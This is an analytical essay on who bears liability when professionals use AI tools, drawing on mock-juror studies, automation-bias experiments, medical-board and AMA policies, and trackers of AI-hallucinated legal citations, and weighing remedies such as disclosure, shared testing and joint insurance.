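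California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used AI from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If an AI agent harms a patient by cancelling a prescription, neither its developer nor the clinic that deployed it can use this defence.

AB 316 does not affect other defences. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or offer evidence that someone else was at fault. A developer can therefore blame the physician for not checking, and a professional guideline is useful evidence for that argument.

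### How mock jurors judge physicians who use AI

Because few cases have reached a verdict, researchers have asked the public to act as jurors. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios in which a physician accepted or rejected an AI recommendation and the patient came to harm. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new participants in 2023 and 2024.

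In the scenario, a physician treating ovarian cancer consults the hospital's AI system about the dose of chemotherapy. The system recommends either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the physician follows the advice or gives the other dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful physicians could have made the same decision. The average ratings from 1,202 Americans were:

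| Dose the physician gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Following the AI's advice raised the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the physician gave, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29. Participants therefore gave at least as much weight to the AI's advice as to normal practice. A physician who followed neither received the lowest rating, though it was still above the midpoint of the scale.

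The 248 German physicians in the study were more lenient. They rated a physician who followed the AI's advice to give an unusual dose about as highly as one who followed its advice to give the standard dose. Their view matters because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. But the results come from a single scenario about a tool the hospital already used routinely, so they don't show how jurors would judge the choice of a bad tool.

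Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a separate experiment about radiologists that randomly assigned more than 1,300 adults to different versions of two malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed. AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI, gives the exact percentages for the versions with AI in its post *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*.

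| What participants learned about the brain bleed case | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | About 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |
| AI found the bleed, but half of its positive results are wrong | 49% |

The gap between the first two rows is small enough to be due to chance, but the third is clearly higher. The result was similar for a missed lung cancer, with 79% siding with the patient when the AI had found the cancer and 64% when it had not. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard health law professor, told Payne that a physician's lawyer would not want the jury to hear that the physician had ignored a device's alerts, and these figures support his view.

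The first row does not show how jurors would treat a physician who refused to use AI, because those participants never learned that a tool was available. Participants also judged only the radiologist, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have preferred to blame the developer.

The last row suggests that understanding a tool can protect the professional legally as well as protect the patient. A radiologist who knew and had recorded the tool's false-alarm rate could explain why she overruled the tool. If she had never asked for the rate, her lawyer would have to look for it and might not find it. This strengthens the case for refusing to buy a tool without published error rates.

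How a radiologist uses the AI may also affect liability. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that she had failed in her duty of care when she had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when she had read it first without the AI and then again with it. The study used the same hypothetical case as the team's earlier work, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

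The patient received the same wrong diagnosis either way, so jurors probably took the second reading mainly as evidence that the radiologist had been careful. Reading twice may also improve diagnosis, since a radiologist who forms her own view before seeing the AI's result is less likely to adopt it. But reading every scan twice takes time, and a hospital that bought the tool to reduce its radiologists' workload could lose much of that benefit.

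## Are professionals the right people to judge AI tools?

A radiologist who reads every scan twice may persuade a jury that she was careful, but she won't learn from this whether the hospital bought a good AI tool. Under the professional codes, she is still answerable for relying on it. Whether she should be depends on what she can judge about a tool.

### Why the duty falls on professionals

The best reason for professionals to judge AI tools is that they know the task. A developer can report how a sepsis model performed on 200,000 adults, but only the physician knows that the patient in front of her is nine years old. Whether a tool is fit for purpose always depends partly on facts the developer doesn't have.

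The professional also holds the client's trust. Techdirt's *Not Ready For Prime Time* (2026), by the lawyer Cathy Gellis, argues that clients hire lawyers for their judgment, and that lawyers must not give it up to an AI system, which cannot take the bar exam or answer to a client. Gellis adds that companies hoping to sell AI to lawyers will have to design products they can use without breaking their professional rules. A professional's duty can therefore put pressure on AI companies, even though the profession's regulator has no power over them.

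That pressure depends on buyers being willing to refuse. Professionals can refuse a tool at the last moment before it affects anyone, which no developer or purchasing department can do. But Gellis also reports that many in-house lawyers now say they will hire only law firms that use AI. A firm with such a client can turn down a particular product but will lose the work if it turns down all of them.

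Finally, a regulator can discipline a professional. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, an article on moral responsibility, argues that professional regulation can weed out poor clinical practice, while software companies face no comparable mechanism. It therefore argues against leaving liability with clinicians, because developers then have little incentive to make their systems work better than profit requires. This overstates the developers' freedom, since the FDA reviews some of their products and the Texas attorney general pursued Pieces over its accuracy claims. But it does expose a weakness in the case for the duty, because a regulator's power to punish physicians is a reason to give them a duty only if they can perform it.

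### Where professionals lack control

Professionals can't get many of the facts they need to judge an AI tool. They usually can't see the training data or the developer's failed tests, and the vendor can replace the model without telling them. *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* adds that patients expect physicians to explain how a tool works and address safety concerns, which may be impossible if nobody can trace the tool's reasoning.

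Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a study about psychiatry, disagreed over whether they, their institution or the developer would be liable for a flawed AI recommendation. One thought it would still be the doctor's fault, because the doctor is supposed to oversee the system.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can end up absorbing the blame despite having had little control over what the system did. The "moral crumple zone" then "protects the integrity of the technological system" at the operator's expense.

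Her first example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open, and the control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water in a crucial tank. The operators inferred the level from another reading, which misled them, and they shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged filters that started the trouble. Within two weeks of the accident, a newspaper's front page blamed it mainly on human error.

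Her second example, the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, is closer to professional AI. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the pilot is the only component that can have malfunctioned. The FDA's clearance of an AI device has a similar gap when it is based on a test with stored scans, because the test covers the software but not how physicians use it.

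Elish does not think this happens with every automated system. In the 1980s a software error caused a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, to give massive overdoses, and the manufacturer got the blame. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and the public heard of it only after months of inquiries. Elish also limits her argument to how people perceive blame and leaves legal liability to others.

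Whether it is fair to blame a professional for an AI tool's failure depends mostly on who chose the tool. A sole practitioner who subscribes to a research product after a ten-minute demonstration had plenty of control, so it is fair to blame her for the choice. A hospital physician whose employer installed the sepsis alert is in nearly the same position as the operators at Three Mile Island, who did not design their control room. A written duty can make the physician's position worse, because if a policy says that physicians should know a tool's training data, an inquiry may assume that they could have known it.

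### The "liability sink"

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) applied Elish's idea to British medical law in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. They argue that a clinician can absorb liability for an AI recommendation while having no part in how the system reached it, much as a heat sink draws unwanted heat out of a machine.

Their example is a system that recommends starting a diabetic patient on insulin. The clinician may accept the advice or make her own decision. She may not know that the system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and its advice may make her doubt her own correct assessment. If the patient sues, she is the "softer target", because a negligence claim against her is easier to prove than a defect in the software, and her employer can pay the damages. She could try to recover part of the money from the developer,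 but the developer may have excluded this in the contract.

*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* reasonably argues that this matters to a clinician even if her employer pays, because a lawsuit can still harm her professionally and personally. Lawton and colleagues add that the employer pays only because a court has found the clinician at fault.

They also predict that many clinicians will refuse the risk and switch the machine off. That has not happened on a large scale. In AMA surveys, the share of American physicians using some form of AI rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. But much of that use was administrative, so the increase is weaker evidence of clinicians' willingness to rely on AI for a diagnosis.

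Lawton, who heads clinical AI at an English hospital trust, listed himself in the article's declaration of interests as "a potential liability sink".

### Did the FSMB make physicians solely liable?

The same dispute became public when the Federation of State Medical Boards published its AI policy in 2024. Speaking at Stanford that May, Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association (AMA), said that the policy created a new duty and that it called for physicians to be "solely liable" for harm from AI tools. Payne reports that Ehrenfeld instead favoured "shared liability", with responsibility going to whoever is best placed to mitigate the harm.

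In its policy, the FSMB calls the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and says physicians should be accountable for any harms that occur, but it does not use the word "solely." It is describing what physicians owe to their medical boards. It also expects hospitals to supply performance reports and developers to build tools that boards can audit. Ehrenfeld said the federal rule on discriminatory tools made the clinician alone liable, but that rule also applies to hospitals and insurers.

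He still had a point, because if hospitals and developers don't give that help, only the physician faces a penalty. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, told Payne that he too was surprised by the emphasis on physicians, and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or implement AI badly. Another lawyer, Bradley Merrill Thompson, thought the policy followed the approach Congress took in 2016, when it left some decision-support software unregulated because the physician makes the decision.

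The AMA's written policy is more precise than Ehrenfeld's remarks. The principles that its House of Delegates adopted in November 2024 would assign liability to whoever is best able to know a system's risks and prevent harm. An employer or insurer that mandates a tool in a way that prevents physicians from reducing the risk should be liable. Developers of autonomous clinical systems should accept liability for their systems' failures. A physician who neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about a tool's quality should not be liable for how it performs.

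The disagreement is smaller than it looked in 2024, and most of it is now about what a physician has "reason to know". If she is supposed to know what data a tool was trained on, as the FSMB expects, then she arguably has reason to know that the data included no children, unless the developer kept it secret. Both organisations also have obvious interests, since the AMA represents physicians and the FSMB represents boards whose only power is over physicians.

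Ehrenfeld's test of who is best placed to prevent harm is a good one, but it doesn't always favour physicians. The physician is usually best placed to prevent a tool from being used on the wrong kind of patient. Setting a threshold so low that false alarms overwhelm staff is the hospital's mistake, and releasing an update that makes the model worse without users noticing is the developer's.

### What physicians do with wrong advice

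All the codes rely on professionals to catch enough of an AI tool's mistakes when they review its output. Researchers test this ability by giving physicians advice that is sometimes wrong.

In its review of research on clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

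| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong. However, the suggestions were simulated, and 30% of them were wrong. A real product with that error rate would not stay in use for long.

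Other experiments have found much smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports on pathology experts who estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images. In 560 assessments with AI support, they dropped a correct judgment for wrong advice 38 times, or about 7%. The rate when the advice was wrong must have been higher, because the 560 include assessments in which it was right. Time pressure did not make these switches more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The AI also led the experts to correct 29 of their own mistakes, slightly fewer than the 38 it introduced.

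*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes an experiment in which 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients, with AI support in a randomly chosen set of them. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the right one in 75% of consultations with the AI and 62% without it. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time.

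Over-reliance does not explain all of these errors, because doctors in the control group, who never saw the suggestion, made the same mistake 39% of the time. The cases were hard, and people and software tended to get them wrong in the same way. The 17-point difference between the groups could be due to chance. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the tool, though they published their data and code. The control group is the most useful part of the design, because any study that counts every shared error as automation bias will exaggerate that bias.

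### Do citations, explanations or training help?

Vendors often answer worries about over-reliance by linking each claim to a source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI answer with its citations, rated whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer.

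The physicians' accuracy rose from 71% to 83% with the tool. They turned 110 wrong answers into right ones and 23 right answers into wrong ones, so the tool was clearly worth having in this test. The trouble came in the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians gave up the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a citation supported the AI, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did.

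These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. Physicians who were already persuaded by the AI may have been more likely to think the source supported its answer. Even so, this is the best evidence yet that links to sources can mislead a careful reader. The physicians opened and judged the sources, which is what the codes call for, and doing so sometimes made them more confident in a wrong answer.

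Explanations of AI advice don't reliably solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that the harder an AI output is to check, the more people defer to it. This casts doubt on PEGNL's reliance on closer review.

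Training alone is not enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included judging its output. Those who received only correct advice scored about 85%, and those who received some deliberately wrong advice scored about 73%. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it helped, only that wrong advice still had a substantial effect. The gap is also between good and bad advice, and a group with no AI might have scored somewhere in between.

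Some evidence suggests that the duty itself could reduce automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), students doing a simulated flight task made fewer automation-bias errors when the researchers told them they would be accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Students in a simulator differ greatly from physicians, who are already accountable in all these experiments and still make the errors. But a professional who feels answerable for a result probably checks it more carefully than one who doesn't.

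Physicians may also behave differently in real clinics than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real consultations, in which physicians' notes showed no detectable difference when a chatbot had helped prepare the consultation. This is some evidence that physicians don't copy the chatbot's output wholesale. The trial didn't plant any serious mistakes, so it doesn't show how physicians react to them.

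*AI Consilium* cites two randomised trials, one from 2026, in which AI improved physicians' performance, but physicians with AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone. This finding is more awkward for the codes, because if review by a professional reliably improved the output, physicians with AI should have done better. However, the trials used written cases in which someone had already collected and selected the facts, so they did not test what a physician adds by noticing that a patient is confused or has stopped taking his tablets.

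Most of this research used models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones give wrong advice less often. That reduces the harm, but a reviewer who has seen 500 good answers in a row is probably less likely to question the next one.

Researchers have run fewer experiments on other professions, but one on auditors found the opposite bias. Commerford and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted a company's own estimate. The auditors proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. Discounting a sound warning can do as much damage as a physician's overreliance on AI. For lawyers, most of the evidence comes from court records, which also have limitations.

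### What 2,334 cases can and cannot show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known list of court decisions about material fabricated by AI. It had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

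Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated content, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It leaves out fake citations that nobody linked to AI, and it can't include those that nobody noticed.

The error rate is the number of filings with fabricated material divided by the number of filings prepared with AI. Nobody knows the second number. With 2,334 cases, the rate would be about 1.2% if there were 200,000 such filings, and about 0.01% if there were 20 million. The count of 2,334 is also too low by an unknown amount.

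Researchers at Stanford have tried to estimate how much AI-assisted text reaches the courts. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit), depending on its settings. The researchers then calibrated their detectors with filings from Charlotin's list, which were almost certainly written with AI. They found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. Their method looks for text that resembles filings with hallucinations, so it may miss people who used AI carefully. It also covers only complaints in four state courts, so it doesn't supply the missing total.

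Robert reports that the count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and does not consider the total very high. He is probably right about the models, given how much they have improved. But lawyers may also be checking more, judges may be writing about invented cases less, and recent decisions may not have reached the list yet. A fall in invented cases also does not mean that misdescribed ones are becoming rarer.

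The list also doesn't show whether lawyers handle these tools better than their clients do. In mid-October Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 885 American entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers, but we can't compare the two groups without knowing how many people in each use AI. The list records the tool as implied or unidentified in 466 of the 587 lawyer entries, so it doesn't show which products are safest either.

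### How professionals choose their tools

Surveys show more about which AI tools professionals use than about how they chose them. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites an industry survey which found that most legal professionals use general-purpose AI tools at work. In another survey, 96% of summer associates at law firms said they had used AI in their work this year, up from 80% a year earlier. Some of them may have compared several products first, but they could also have used a chatbot already on their phone without considering others.

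In the AMA's late-2024 survey, more than 80% of physicians said that a feedback channel, privacy assurances and good integration with their record system were important to adopting AI. These are sensible requirements that a busy physician can judge for herself, but a tool could meet all three and still miss a third of sepsis cases.

Taken with the experiments, this suggests that professionals are good judges of whether a tool suits a case and fairly good judges of an individual output when they can check it quickly. They are poor judges of how often a tool is wrong, and several proposed remedies would have someone else assess that.

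### Let firms and hospitals choose

An organisation can pay specialists, test a tool on thousands of its own records and refuse to sign a contract without the developer's results. Audit firms already have to do something like this. The work mainly takes staff time. The Stanford audit of two models took 115 hours, so a thousand hospitals repeating it would spend 115,000 hours on just those two models.

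Hospitals have reason to resist the duty if it comes with liability for choosing badly, as Cohen suggested it should. The duty should carry that liability, because otherwise physicians would have less control than before and the same share of the blame. The remedy also doesn't help sole practitioners, who buy their own tools.

### Publish approved lists

A regulator or professional body could test common products and publish a list of those that passed. This would save members a great deal of work, but the body would need permanent testing staff, since the results for one version are weak evidence about the next. It would also have to approve each tool only for particular tasks. A product that is excellent at summarising leases may be hopeless at finding case law, and general approval would encourage people to use it for both.

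The FSMB opposes board rules on specific uses of AI, but in the same policy it said it should write guidance for boards on the capabilities and limits of the most commonly used tools. If it shared this guidance with physicians, they would get much of the benefit of an approved list without a legal ban on unlisted tools.

### Make developers disclose

Disclosure is the easiest remedy for professionals, because one developer can write down once what thousands of users would otherwise have to find out. Disclosure could also reduce automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs, which is hard if its error rate is secret.

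Developers pay to prepare the figures and may have to reveal information to their competitors. The federal government has just ended the labels for predictive tools in health-record software, but the Federation of State Medical Boards supports standards that would require developers to disclose information about their training data, including its breakdown by race.

### Share the testing

Professionals could pool their results, or an independent body could test products for all of them. Some of the necessary tools are already free. The Free Law Project, the nonprofit that published Hicks's article, builds tools that let anyone check AI's legal work against real court records, but these help only with verification.

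Shared testing costs less than having everyone repeat the same work, but someone has to pay for it and keep it up to date. The main opposition comes from vendors. Large legal publishers have declined or withdrawn from independent tests, and a bar association can't force them to take part. Its members could, if they refused together to buy any product without published results. This would be a better use of their buying power than leaving each lawyer to refuse alone.

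### Share the liability

Lawton and colleagues discuss Smith and Fotheringham's proposal that clinicians and software companies pay into a joint insurance scheme to compensate patients harmed by AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, a medical review, likewise favours shared and strict liability. A patient could then receive compensation without first working out whether the physician or the software was at fault.

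The companies would pass at least part of their premiums on to hospitals through higher prices, and small developers might struggle to get insurance. Large developers are likely to oppose the arrangement, judging by their arguments in court that chatbots are not products. A flat split would also weaken everyone's incentive to take care, because participants would pay the same however careful they were. Insurers could correct for this by charging less to developers that publish their error rates and to hospitals that test tools before buying them.

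Lawton and colleagues would also change the tools. In the diabetes example, the software would predict the patient's blood test results and risk of a heart attack under each treatment, instead of recommending insulin. The clinician would discuss these predictions with the patient before they decided together. She would remain liable for the decision, but she would really have made it, and faulty predictions would fall under product liability. This might take longer than accepting a recommendation, and nobody has shown that clinicians would be better at spotting a wrong prediction than a wrong recommendation. A trial like the Spanish one could test this fairly cheaply.
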